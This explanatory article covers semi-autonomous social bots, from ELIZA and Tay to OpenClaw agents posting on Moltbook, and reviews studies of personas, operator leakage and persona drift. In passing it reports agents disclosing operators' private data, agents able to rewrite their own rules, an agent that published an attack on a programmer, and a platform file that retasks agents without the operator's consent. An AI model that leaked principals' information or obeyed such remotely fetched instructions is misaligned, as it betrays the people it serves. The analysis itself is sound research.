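# Semi-autonomous social bots: design, deception and responsibility

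## What makes a social bot semi-autonomous

A social bot is a program that posts, replies or acts in other ways through an account in an online social space such as Twitter, Reddit or a Slack channel. Some social bots publish earthquake alerts, write poems or answer customers' questions, while others repeat a political slogan from hundreds of accounts at once. The simplest only send text that a person has already written. Many others are semi-autonomous, meaning that their maker decides part of their behaviour and the rest depends on algorithms, trained models and what strangers type. People usually judge a message by what its author meant, but a semi-autonomous bot can post a message that nobody meant. This makes questions of deception, blame and legal liability harder than they are for ordinary speech.

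The definition comes from *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016), an essay by thirteen researchers, journalists and bot makers, including Meredith Broussard, Madeleine Elish and the poet and bot maker Allison Parrish. It describes the behaviour of bots as "partially a function of the intentions that a programmer builds into them" and partially the product of "algorithms and machine learning abilities that respond to a plenitude of inputs". The essay grew out of a workshop for people who build and study bots. Samuel Woolley organised it as the first "provocateur in residence" at Data & Society, a New York research institute that gave him the week-long post in December 2015. *Talking bots* (Data & Society, 2016) lists the resulting work, which included shorter pieces by single participants as well as the joint essay, published by the technology site Motherboard in February 2016 as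 "How to Think About Bots".

Woolley and his co-authors looked at bots from the positions of the designer, the implementer and the regulator. People who lose patience with an automated phone line blame the human behind it, but that blame can be misplaced, because designers program some bots to do things "independent from and even unanticipated by their creators". The essay still asks designers to work out and state the values built into a bot before they release it. The implementer is the person who puts a bot to work, and the essay's examples come from journalism. One is @congressedits, which tweeted when someone edited Wikipedia anonymously from the US Congress. A news bot that receives bad data will publish errors and could commit libel, so the implementer has to be ready for it to do something he or she would never have done. In 2016, the regulators were mostly the platforms themselves.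 The essay supports rules against particular behaviour, such as interfering in how people vote or choose medical treatment, and opposes a blanket ban, which would have removed news bots and joke bots along with the propaganda.

Woolley and colleagues wrote that a bot's unpredictability "doesn't mean that responsibility doesn't exist. It means that it's complicated", but they did not say how to divide that responsibility. Parrish, one of the thirteen people who wrote the essay, seems to have found even this too soft. In *Bots*, her own piece from the same week, she insisted that automated agents "always reflect and carry out the will of their creators", and warned that the appearance of automatic procedure makes authors feel less answerable. The two statements are compatible, because a creator can fully intend a procedure without knowing which sentence it will produce. How far that intention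 extends to the sentence depends on the kind of bot.

### One message, four bots

Suppose someone posts "I am very unhappy these days" and four bots reply.

A bot with fixed replies matches keywords to lines its maker has written. If a post contains the word "unhappy", for example, the bot might reply "Sorry to hear that, here is a number you can call". *Social Bots* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017) gives the code for a Twitter bot, no more than thirty lines long, that detects posts on chosen topics and greets whoever wrote them. The maker of such a scripted bot could list every possible output in advance, but not every occasion on which it would appear. Casey Kolderup's @wowwwrude, one of Parrish's examples, replied at random to its followers' tweets with the phrase "wow rude". Kolderup could not know whether the reply would appear under a joke or under news of a death.

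A bot that recombines text at random often uses a Markov chain. For each word in a source text, the program lists the words that came next. It picks a starting word, draws one of the recorded followers, then a follower of that word, and so on until it has a sentence. The maker could list every word and every pair of neighbouring words that can appear, since they all come from the source text, but there are too many possible sentences to read. If each word has five possible followers, a single starting word leads to 5⁹, or nearly two million, ten-word strings. A maker who wants more control can shuffle larger pieces, as Liam Cooke did with @poem_exe, which builds new haiku out of whole lines from old ones.

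A bot can also take its source text from its users. Lloyd (2016), in *Our friends, the bots?*, described a Markov bot called "almosthuman" that took in the entire chat history of one Slack channel and joined the conversation at random intervals, at least once every fifteen messages. A bot that keeps adding new messages to its source text learns from its users in the plainest sense. Its answer to an unhappy message would depend on how the group talks about unhappiness, and that message would become material for later replies. The algorithm may be the same as in a bot that shuffles a fixed text, but the maker can no longer list even the words the bot might use. Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that the Institute of Network Cultures has used as an example of semi-autonomous software, is the notorious case. Users fed it abuse, it posted abuse, and Microsoft switched it off.

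The last bot runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. Its maker writes a few lines of instruction ("you are a cheerful gardener"), picks a model and connects it to an account. The reply might offer sympathy and suggest planting bulbs. The maker could have listed the instructions, the actions open to the bot and perhaps some banned words in advance, but not the possible outputs. If the model works with 50,000 word pieces, there are around 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty pieces, and no short rule identifies the ones the model is likely to produce. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts older bots, which followed predefined scripts, with newer ones that generate personalised text to suit the context. This two-way split leaves out the shuffling and learning bots that came between.

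Along this range, makers become less able to list a bot's outputs in advance, but they can become more able to steer those outputs on average. The maker of a language-model bot can write "be kind" and will usually get kindness, whereas the maker of a Markov bot has no good way to ask for it. This ability to steer may be why makers of language-model bots feel in charge until a bot produces something odd.

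### The five inputs

The idea fits in one line. Let *y* be what the bot posts at a given moment *t*:

*yₜ* = *f*(*d*, *θ*, *mₜ*, *xₜ*, *rₜ*)

Here *d* is the design: code, rules, persona, posting schedule. The trained parameters are *θ*, the numbers that a model acquired in training. Memory, *m*, is whatever the bot has kept from earlier exchanges, *x* is the current input, and *r* is chance, the result of any random draw. Memory also needs a rule of its own, because each exchange can change it:

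*mₜ₊₁* = *g*(*mₜ*, *xₜ*, *yₜ*)

The bot's own output sits inside that second line. A bot with memory can therefore respond tomorrow to something it posted today.

The maker fully chooses only the bot's design. With a language model, the maker selects an existing model but sets none of its parameters. In a Markov bot, the parameters are just counts of which word followed which in a source text. The maker selects that text and could, with patience, read all the counts. The maker never sees the input or the random draw before the bot acts. The bot's memory starts out empty or with contents the maker put there, then fills up with other people's words and the bot's own.

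The fixed-reply bot has no trained parameters, memory or randomness, and the input only selects a line from the table without becoming part of the text. The shuffling bot adds parameters and randomness. The learning bot stores users' messages in memory and uses them to update its parameters. The language-model bot can have all five terms.

A bot can surprise its maker without any randomness if its input is open-ended. Even if a language-model bot always produces the same post from the same design, parameters, memory and input, its maker cannot list every post it might produce, because the maker cannot list every input. Randomness is the point of some bots, such as the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on random purchases, but it probably explains less of bots' surprising behaviour than people assume.

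### ELIZA as a test of the definition

Woolley and his co-authors traced semi-autonomy back to ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Many people call it the first chatbot. ELIZA did not learn, so it fits awkwardly with a definition that mentions machine learning.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method with the example of a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem interested, he asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", repeating the rest without understanding it. ELIZA did the same with pairs of rules, each made up of a pattern and a template. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, kept the one with the highest rank, and tried its patterns. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. The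 matching template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserts the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

ELIZA already had most of the five inputs. It kept a counter so that when the same pattern matched again, it could move on to the next template in its list. It also used randomness and memory. When "my" was the leading keyword, it picked one of four special templates at random and stored the result, which it could use later as a remark beginning "Earlier you said" if a message contained no keyword. The missing input was trained parameters. ELIZA discarded nearly all the text it received, and Weizenbaum only hoped that a later program would learn from the people it talked to.

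ELIZA could change, but only when a person edited it. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got an original version running on an emulated IBM 7094 and found a working "teaching" mode, which Weizenbaum had barely mentioned in print. A user typed a plus sign and then commands to add, replace or rank rules. They taught the program to respond to "hi", typed "hi to all my friends", and got back "your friends", because the old rule for "my" outranked the new one. They also found that a sentence such as "you are 999 today" crashed the program because it treated the number as a memory address. So a program that did not learn, and whose rules a person could read in full, still did things its makers had not foreseen.

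*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) calls ELIZA strictly procedural, with "a set number of responses", and contrasts it with bots that use machine learning to adapt to a conversation. ELIZA's templates were set in number, but its responses were not, because each template had a slot that any words could fill. The paper is still right about the larger difference, since Tay's users could change how it spoke to everybody else, while nothing a user typed in conversation altered ELIZA's rules.

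If ELIZA counts, the 2016 definition in practice requires an open response to input but not learning. An earthquake bot that inserts a magnitude and a distance into a fixed sentence also meets that test, because it responds to inputs that its maker did not choose. Any cut-off that excluded it would be arbitrary, so it seems better to treat semi-autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much of a post can come from somewhere other than the maker. For the earthquake bot this is a few numbers, for ELIZA a whole clause, and for a language-model bot every word.

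People used ELIZA one at a time at typewriter terminals, so it was not a social bot in the sense of a program with an account in an online social space. According to Jeff Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum did not intend it as a chatbot either.

### Two other ways of sorting bots

Most research on bots sorts them differently. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 peer-reviewed papers in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* and found that the papers repeatedly distinguished bots by whether they are meant to cause harm and whether they imitate humans. Combining the two distinctions gives six categories.

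| Imitation of humans | Malicious | Neutral | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bots that fake a grassroots campaign; copies of real users' accounts | Humorous bots | Chat bots |
| Low or none | Spam bots | Nonsense bots | News bots; earthquake warnings; anti-vandalism bots on Wikipedia |

Stieglitz and colleagues reserve the word "social" for bots in the top row, and many researchers still use it this way. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026), for example, defines social bots as automated accounts that mimic humans and influence discussion. The earthquake bot doesn't meet this definition, even though it posts on social media, so figures and findings about "social bots" often leave out openly automated accounts.

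The grid is useful for studying propaganda but reveals little about semi-autonomy, because it records the maker's intent and the surface imitation in the output, not where the output came from. Microsoft built Tay as a benign chat bot, so the grid would still class its intent as benign while it was posting abuse.

Grimme and colleagues sorted social bots by how much a human controls them. Their definition covers "(semi-)automatic agents" that serve a purpose by communicating in online media, from unattended programs to accounts that people partly steer. "Semi" here means that a person does some of the work, which differs from semi-autonomy, as their own experiment shows. With the German television station Pro7, they ran thirty fake Twitter accounts. Software gave each account a daily rhythm with rest periods, chose whom to follow and unfollowed those who did not follow back, while humans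 wrote the content. In eight days the accounts gained about 1,350 followers. When the team revealed what the accounts were, some followers were amused and others were angry.

The bots built by Grimme's team automated the timing and the choice of whom to approach, but people wrote the text. The team could have listed every sentence the bots posted. By contrast, when a language-model bot posts unattended, no human is at work and no list of its sentences exists. A bot's place on one of the two scales does not reveal its place on the other. Grimme's team left the writing to people for a practical reason, which language models have since removed. In 2017, writing software that could produce creative posts would have taken them far more effort than the rest of the system, which they built in less than two days.

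The middle of the human-control scale is also poorly defined. Researchers call an account that mixes automation with human curation a "cyborg", but Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg. They ask whether scheduling tweets in advance is enough.

### The four parties

Behind a post by a semi-autonomous bot there are up to four parties, and each has a hand on different terms of the function.

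The designer writes the program, the rules or the character. The operator, roughly the essay's "implementer", sets the bot running and can stop it. These are often the same person, but when a semi-random text bot posted a death threat on Twitter in 2015, its programmer and its Amsterdam owner were different people.

The essay's three positions do not include the model developer, the organisation that trained the language model a bot runs on. The text bots that the workshop participants described used word lists, templates and Markov chains, all of which a maker could build alone. Today the model usually comes from a company that may never learn the bot exists.

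The platform is the site on which the bot acts. It controls what an account may do and how fast, and it affects what reaches the bot. Grimme and colleagues noted that Twitter's public feed in most cases passed on only about 1 to 40 per cent of the posts, depending on the topic and the traffic, so a bot listening to the feed could respond only to a sample that Twitter had selected. A platform can also remove a bot without consulting anyone. Twitter removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism, apparently because it had broken a technical limit after hostile users reported it.

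The people who talk to a bot also shape its output, sometimes more than anyone else. They are not a fifth party in the same sense, because they did not set up the bot and may not know they are talking to one.

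## How instructions, a trained model and surroundings combine in one post

A language-model bot can draw on all five inputs at once, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, makes this somewhat easier because it keeps most of the inputs in separate text files that anyone with access to the computer can open. An agent is a language-model bot that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take several steps without a person prompting each one. The programmer Peter Steinberger introduced OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot and has renamed it twice since.

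People typically run an OpenClaw agent as a personal assistant for email, calendars and files. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026, lets these agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. Humans are only supposed to watch, although posting times suggest that people steered some of the accounts. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, toured the site two days after it opened. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), he reported plenty of "science fiction slop" about consciousness, along with useful technical posts, such as one agent's account of learning to operate an Android phone remotely. Fortune (2026) found a bot complaining about its human and another claiming to have a sister, and quoted an observer who thought Moltbook was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs".

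### One cycle of an agent on Moltbook

Suppose an accountant runs an OpenClaw agent to keep track of her email. She has added a line to its persona file describing it as a cheerful gardener and has let it join Moltbook. One night it posts: "My human did tax returns past midnight again. Even tomatoes need the dark." The post is invented, but an ordinary cycle could produce something like it.

To sign her agent up for Moltbook, the accountant sent it a link to a text file on the site. As Willison explained, the file contains commands for installing Moltbook's instructions and registering an account. It also adds a periodic task to the agent's list, which is to fetch another file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. Moltbook can therefore change part of the agent's routine at any time without asking the operator. Willison hoped that the site's owner would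 never abuse this power and that nobody would break into the site.

Each cycle starts when the heartbeat fires. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of thirty minutes, or an hour with some ways of connecting to Anthropic's models. At each beat, the framework sends the model the same instruction to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The framework normally discards that reply, so most beats leave no visible trace. If HEARTBEAT.md exists but is blank, the framework skips the beat to save money. If the file is missing, the beat goes ahead and "the model decides what to do". The operator can change the interval, the message and the hours of activity. If she keeps the defaults, OpenClaw's developers have made these design choices for a bot they don't know exists.

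Next, the framework assembles the context, the text that the model reads before it writes. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) presents a forensic examination of OpenClaw's files. SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, including its character and limits. AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, including an instruction to read the two most recent files of daily notes. USER.md records what the agent has learned about its operator, and MEMORY.md holds notes meant to last longer. Smaller files hold the agent's name and technical details. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The paper notes that the framework inserts the configuration files into the context on every turn, and that the agent can edit all of them, including its own operating instructions.

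The accountant wrote one line about gardening, and the rest of her persona file is the default text. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints that default, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and then encourages the agent to have opinions and to disagree. Some of the musing about identity on Moltbook may come more from those sentences than from anything an operator or a model developer intended.

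The tax returns come from the accountant's own conversation with her agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat runs by default in the agent's main session, the continuing conversation in which the operator gives it work. The model therefore also receives the history of that conversation, which can reach about 100,000 tokens, or word pieces. An operator can switch to isolated sessions, which reduce the total to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. If the accountant has not changed the setting, her agent has her late-night requests in its context when it opens Moltbook, although she never supplied them for use in a public post.

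The agent then reads the feed. In the routine that Wilson and colleagues wrote for their agents, each agent checks its notifications, answers comments on its own posts, requests the 25 newest posts and finds three to comment on. Other agents, with other personas, models and operators, wrote those posts, and the platform set what counts as a post and the order in which posts arrive. The accountant's agent got its subject from one of the 25, a post about whether agents should rest between heartbeats.

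The model, which the accountant picked and its developer trained, turns all of this into two sentences. The result depends partly on chance, because the model usually draws each word piece at random from several plausible ones. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. Given the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md. They attribute such differences to random sampling, small variations in the context that the framework assembles, and changing replies from outside services.

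The agent publishes through a tool, in this case a web request to Moltbook. The default operating rules list public posts under "Ask first", but a Moltbook routine has the agent post if it has something to contribute. The framework does not settle that conflict, so whether the agent posts depends on how the model weighs the two instructions. When Wilson and colleagues ran their agents, Moltbook responded to a new post with a deliberately garbled arithmetic problem and kept the post hidden until the agent solved it. The agent had five minutes to do so, and ten failures could lead to suspension.

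Last, the agent updates its memory. It saves the time of the visit and may add a note, perhaps that the tomato line was popular. When a session grows too long for the model, the framework replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit details. The next cycle starts from this altered memory.

This may make the agents sound more enterprising than they are. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, people started most of the agents' actions. The agents very rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal without explicit instructions to do so, and they tended to ask for directions even after being told to act alone, perhaps partly because heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed in the version they used at first. On Moltbook, though, an agent needs little initiative. The platform supplies the instruction to visit and take part, and an agent can post for weeks by following it.

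### Changing the persona, the model or the rules

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University tried to find out how much each ingredient matters by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live site for a week in spring 2026. A scheduled job started each agent every twenty minutes, for about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had a different persona file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules. All thirteen used the same HEARTBEAT.md.

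The persona files contained strong instructions. Oracle was to write one precise sentence in place of a paragraph, with no questions. Explainer was to leave every idea "fully unpacked" and use headers or numbered steps in long answers. Contrarian was to play devil's advocate even for positions it agreed with, and Mirror was to reflect the tone and wording of whoever it talked to. The extra rules combined high or low autonomy with memory or no memory.

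| What differed | Agent | Mean words per post or comment | Contradiction rate (%) | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | Control, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona file | Oracle | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Persona file | Explainer | 261.5 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Persona file | Contrarian | 122.1 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Persona file | Mirror | 84.3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 215.9 | 16.3 | 5 |
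| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190.9 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 95.6 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Model | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.5 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Rules | Maverick: high autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Rules | Drifter: high autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Rules | Sentinel: low autonomy, memory | 84.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Rules | Ghost: low autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 7.0 | 11 |

The contradiction rate is the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" divided by the number of sentences. Contrarian used about one such phrase for every three sentences. The measure is crude, since "small but useful" counts as a contradiction, but Contrarian scored three times as high as the control agent running on the same model.

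Output length varied by a factor of 28 across personas, 2.3 across models and 1.4 across the four sets of rules. Wilson and colleagues call the persona file "the dominant behavioral lever" in their abstract but later conclude that no layer dominates everywhere, which seems the better reading. Nearly all of the 28-fold range comes from Oracle, a character written to say almost nothing. Without Oracle, the personas differ by a factor of 3.1, not far from the difference between models. The experiment shows that a persona file can change an agent's behavior greatly when its author wants it to, but not how much the milder files of ordinary operators change theirs.

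Each condition had only one agent. Four hundred sessions make that agent's average fairly stable, but the sessions are not independent, because most of the agents carried memory forward and all of them could respond to that week's events. Nobody ran two identical Oracles, or two identical controls, to see how much they would differ. Such differences could explain a gap between 85 and 93 words, though probably not one between 9 and 261.

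The message that started each session also differed between parts of the experiment. For the persona agents and the control, it included a reminder to engage according to the personality in SOUL.md, so the persona agents were pointed to the file under test every twenty minutes. The agents with different rules got a reminder about AGENTS.md, and the agents with different models got a message that only mentioned engaging with the platform. Comparing Opus with the control therefore mixes a change of model with a change of prompt. Among the four models that shared a prompt, mean length still ranged from 96 to 216 words, so the choice of model made some difference. The finding that all four contradicted more than the control is less certain, because their prompt also differed from the control's.

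Ghost's behavior was the strangest result. Its rules discouraged it from joining new communities without careful thought and asked it to prefer short responses and stay silent when in doubt. Yet it posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the experiment, and wrote the longest messages of the four agents with extra rules. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory it could not form a habit of returning to the same places. They note that Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules plus memory, kept to four communities. But Drifter had no memory either, and it visited only five. If a lack of memory makes agents roam, it did so here only when combined with cautious rules, and it is not obvious why it would. Chance is also a serious possible explanation, since there was only one agent of each kind and the communities they encountered depended partly on who was posting,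 because they read the 25 newest posts from across the site.

Maverick's rules encouraged it to express opinions and take positions, yet its contradiction rate was well below the control's. Its share of questions rose instead, to more than three times that of the other three agents with added rules. An operator chooses the instructions, but the model's training plays a large part in their effect.

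### What agents pick up from their operators

The instructions discussed so far were written on purpose, but the accountant never configured her agent to talk about her tax returns. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, looked for this kind of leakage on a large scale. Moltbook publicly links each agent to the Twitter account of the person who claimed it. By 2 February about 1.6 million agents had registered, but only 20,894 had posted anything. Dropping agents without a usable Twitter account left 10,659 pairs of agents and operators.

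They measured 43 features of the writing of both the operator and the agent in each pair. Six features covered topics such as cryptocurrency, seven covered values, twelve covered emotional tone, and eighteen covered style, such as the share of capital letters. For each feature, they ranked all the operators, for example by how often each mentioned cryptocurrency, ranked the agents in the same way, and compared the two rankings using a Spearman rank correlation. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation.

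The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, but small. The median across all features was 0.067. The highest value was 0.174, for capital letters, while the correlation was 0.166 for cryptocurrency words and 0.001 for words of joy. The square of a rank correlation is the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so the typical feature of an operator accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation among agents, and the strongest for about 3 per cent.

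These figures probably understate the resemblance. The researchers collected at most ten tweets per person, and half of the agents had posted no more than twice, so both profiles are noisy. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one person's style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15. By that standard, 0.07 is quite high for an agent and its operator. When they shuffled the pairs 10,000 times, the real pairs were more alike than the random ones on all 37 features, so shared interests among Moltbook users don't fully explain the resemblance.

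Luo and colleagues conclude that agents most likely come to resemble their operators through accumulated interaction, absorbing their language and concerns from everyday use. Operators could also create the resemblance by describing themselves in the persona file. Luo and colleagues could not see those files, which sit on private computers, so they looked at the public bio on Moltbook instead. About half of the agents had no bio. Among those, 33 of the 37 features still showed a significant correlation, and the median was slightly higher, at 0.074. Pairs who matched in one respect, such as emotional tone, also tended to match in others, such as style. An operator who had configured only particular traits would not produce that pattern.

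The main session offers a plausible mechanism for this, but the test is weaker than it looks. The agent writes its own bio when it registers, so an agent with an empty bio can still have a filled-in persona file. A single persona file written in the operator's own voice could also explain why the agent resembles the operator in every respect. An operator who writes the file in lower case, with a few complaints about token prices, gives the model a sample of their style as well as instructions. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a single comprehensive configuration, and describe their conclusion as "one of consistency, not proof".

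Several other things could create a resemblance:

- Some operators may have written the posts themselves. The researchers removed 942 accounts whose posting times looked human, and then, with a stricter rule, 2,142. In those two tests 36 and 32 of the 37 features survived, so this can't be the whole story.
- Moltbook might have fed operators' tweets to the agents. Its privacy policy mentions no permission to read them, and access on that scale would have been expensive.
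- Influence could run the other way. The paper's introduction excludes this on the ground that the tweets came first, but the team collected each person's latest tweets on 7 February, five days after it collected the posts, with no cut-off at the date when the agent started. An operator might tweet about what the agent had been posting, or let the agent draft the tweets.
- A shared language might contribute. The word lists are in English and the cleaning step removes characters such as Chinese ones, so a Chinese-speaking operator and a Chinese-posting agent would both score near zero on many features.

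The resemblance is real but small, and how it arises is uncertain. The more pressing issue for operators is that their agents may also reveal personal information about them. Luo and colleagues used a language model to check all 44,588 posts for such information, excluding anything already in the agent's bio. They found it in 14 per cent of the posts, which came from 34.6 per cent of the agents. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 12 per cent of the flagged posts were false alarms.

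"Sensitive" covers a wide range here. Three quarters of the revealing posts disclosed something about the operator's work, and a remark about helping "my human with Android development" was enough to count. Only 1 per cent of agents disclosed something about health and 4 per cent something about money, but a few of those posts gave alarming details of medical conditions and seized bank accounts. Nearly half of the revealing posts were negative or mocking in tone, which suggests that operators had not asked for them. The default persona file that Wilson and colleagues used a few months later includes the line "Private things stay private. Period." If the January version also had that line, many agents disclosed private things despite it.

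Some of these facts may also be false. An agent that claims to have a sister could also invent a bankruptcy, and Luo and colleagues checked only a few cases against the operators' tweets, where the information did not appear. A rise of one standard deviation in an agent's overall resemblance to its operator went with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the likelihood that it revealed something. This fits the idea that agents draw on the same private context for both the resemblance and the disclosures, but an effect this small is weak support for it.

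### Persona drift

If an agent's surroundings influence its posts, its behaviour might gradually move away from the character it was given, which researchers call persona drift. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported persona drift across Moltbook as a whole. Its dataset combines ten public collections and covers 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments from the site's first month.

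They took each agent's public profile text as its persona, provided that it had at least 50 characters, which 22 per cent of the agents met. They then used a small language model to convert the profile and every post or comment into embeddings, lists of numbers that come out similar for texts on similar subjects. The similarity of a profile *u* and a post *v* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

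sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

To estimate how similar posts and profiles would be by chance, the researchers paired posts with the profiles of randomly chosen agents. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.491. Only 5 per cent exceeded 0.698, which became the threshold for counting a post as a match with its author's profile. When compared with their actual authors' profiles, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments passed. By this measure, posts matched their own author's profile hardly more often than a randomly chosen agent's.

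For agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell each day, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh, which is below the shuffled median. Each day's figure averages everything since the agent started, so the later posts alone probably scored even lower. The fall is small, though, at about a fifth of the standard deviation among agents, and it may not reflect a change of character. New forum members often begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a profile. If agents do the same, similarity will drop once the introductions are over.

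Feng and colleagues found a larger fall after an agent's most upvoted post. For 9,214 agents with at least three posts, they compared what each agent wrote before that post with what it wrote afterwards. Average similarity to the agent's profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71 per cent of the agents moved away from their profiles. The researchers interpret this shift as an effect of social reward.

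Upvotes on Moltbook do not change the model's parameters, so an agent there does not learn from approval in the way that a learning bot such as Tay learned from its users' messages. An upvote can affect an agent only through its context, by appearing in the notifications or in a note that the agent writes for itself. That is possible, and the accountant's agent might well produce more tomato lines after a success. But comparing an agent's posts before and after its best post can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of time. Splitting each agent's history at a random post would have provided a baseline.

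A flood of automated posts also casts doubt on the drift tests. In February a token-minting game took over much of the site, with agents posting strings of code to claim units of a currency called mbc-20. These posts made up 57 per cent of all posts in the data, with more than 356,000 on 9 February alone. The paper doesn't mention removing them from the drift tests. An agent that switched from posting about poetry to minting tokens would show a steep loss of similarity. Its behaviour would have changed, but the change would be more like joining a craze than gradually losing its character.

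This need not contradict the Columbia experiment, in which agents followed their personas closely, because the two studies measured different things. Wilson and colleagues compared an agent's manner, such as how long its writing was and how readily it argued, with the private file that sets its character. Feng and colleagues compared the subjects an agent wrote about with a public blurb it had written at registration. An agent whose profile mentions cryptocurrency taxes and whose persona file calls for patient explanation might spend a week patiently explaining consciousness. It would have drifted by Feng's method but would still be a faithful Explainer by the Columbia measures. The accountant's gardener could likewise post about sleep, taxes and token prices and sound like a gardener throughout.

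The Columbia team also took steps to keep its agents' behavior stable. It reminded the persona agents of their files at every session and gave no agent permission to edit its own SOUL.md, a precaution prompted by the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a programmer. Ordinary agents have no such restraint by default. Because the team reported averages for the whole week, its results cannot rule out drift over those seven days.

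"Drift" can therefore mean at least three things. An agent may change its persona file and then follow the new character faithfully. The file may stay the same while the conversation grows, until a character description of a few hundred words sits among 100,000 tokens of other material. Or the agent may change topics to match its feed while keeping the same manner. The Moltbook data best fit this change of topic, and nobody has yet measured the other two on the site.

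### Why no single percentage fits

The parts of the accountant's post come from different sources. The mention of tomatoes comes from the line she chose to write, and the neat phrasing comes mostly from the model she selected. The mention of tax returns comes from what the agent picked up while working for her, and the subject of rest comes from another agent, which she has never heard of. The decision to post at all came from a routine that the platform supplied and she accepted.

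The evidence for these shares is uneven. The operator's choices can have the largest effect, at least on manner and when the instructions are forceful. An operator who keeps the default files has chosen very little, even though her agent may have a marked character. The selected model sets a baseline for length and tone, and it also determines how strongly each instruction affects the agent. What the agent absorbs seems to have a weak influence on style, but it can lead the agent to reveal a private fact to strangers, and one such post may matter more to the operator than many posts in a borrowed tone. The influence of other agents and the platform is the least well measured. The feed probably has the most influence on what an agent talks about, but no experiment has yet given identical agents different feeds. A 2023 simulation of a small town with 25 agents, which Wilson and colleagues mention,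 traced rumours and friendships to memory and reflection more than to the agents' initial descriptions.

Saying that an agent's behaviour is 60 per cent persona and 30 per cent model would have no fixed meaning, because the effect of each ingredient depends on the others. Suppose that a terse persona produces 10 words on one model and 20 on another, and that a wordy persona produces 100 and 200. Moving from the shortest combination to the longest adds 190 words. If the persona changes first, it adds 90 words and the model adds the remaining 100, so the model accounts for 53 per cent of the increase. If the model changes first, it adds only 10 words and accounts for 5 per cent. Neither order is more correct than the other. Wilson and colleagues never ran Oracle on Opus, or any other persona on a second model, so the numbers needed for such a calculation do not exist yet.

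The shares would also depend on which agents were compared. Personas will look decisive in a test with extreme personas and similar models, but not in one with mild personas and very different models. The shares would also vary by trait, since length, subject and indiscretion each depend on different inputs.

The cause of a single post is harder to establish. An investigator would want to rerun the model with the same inputs, change one of them and see whether the post still appeared. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not keep the full context that the model read when it wrote the post. The files may have changed since, and even a perfect copy of the inputs might not produce the same post. At most, an investigator could estimate how often a post of that kind would appear with and without the gardening line in the file.

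## How bots come to do things nobody asked for

A maker with a harmless aim decides some parts of a bot's behaviour and leaves others open, and the unwanted act comes from an open part. Even when nobody can reconstruct how a particular post was produced, investigators can often tell which kind of open part it came from. In five well-known cases between 2014 and 2025, the source was a random draw, users' messages, a large body of training data, or a plain instruction that the model applied too widely.

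### A random draw from an open list

In October 2014, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, Swiss artists who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, set up an installation in a St. Gallen gallery without choosing what it would contain. Once a week, their bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, picked a random item within a budget of $100 from Agora, an online black market that took bitcoin, and had the seller post it to the gallery. Humans helped only by solving Captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, according to CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014).

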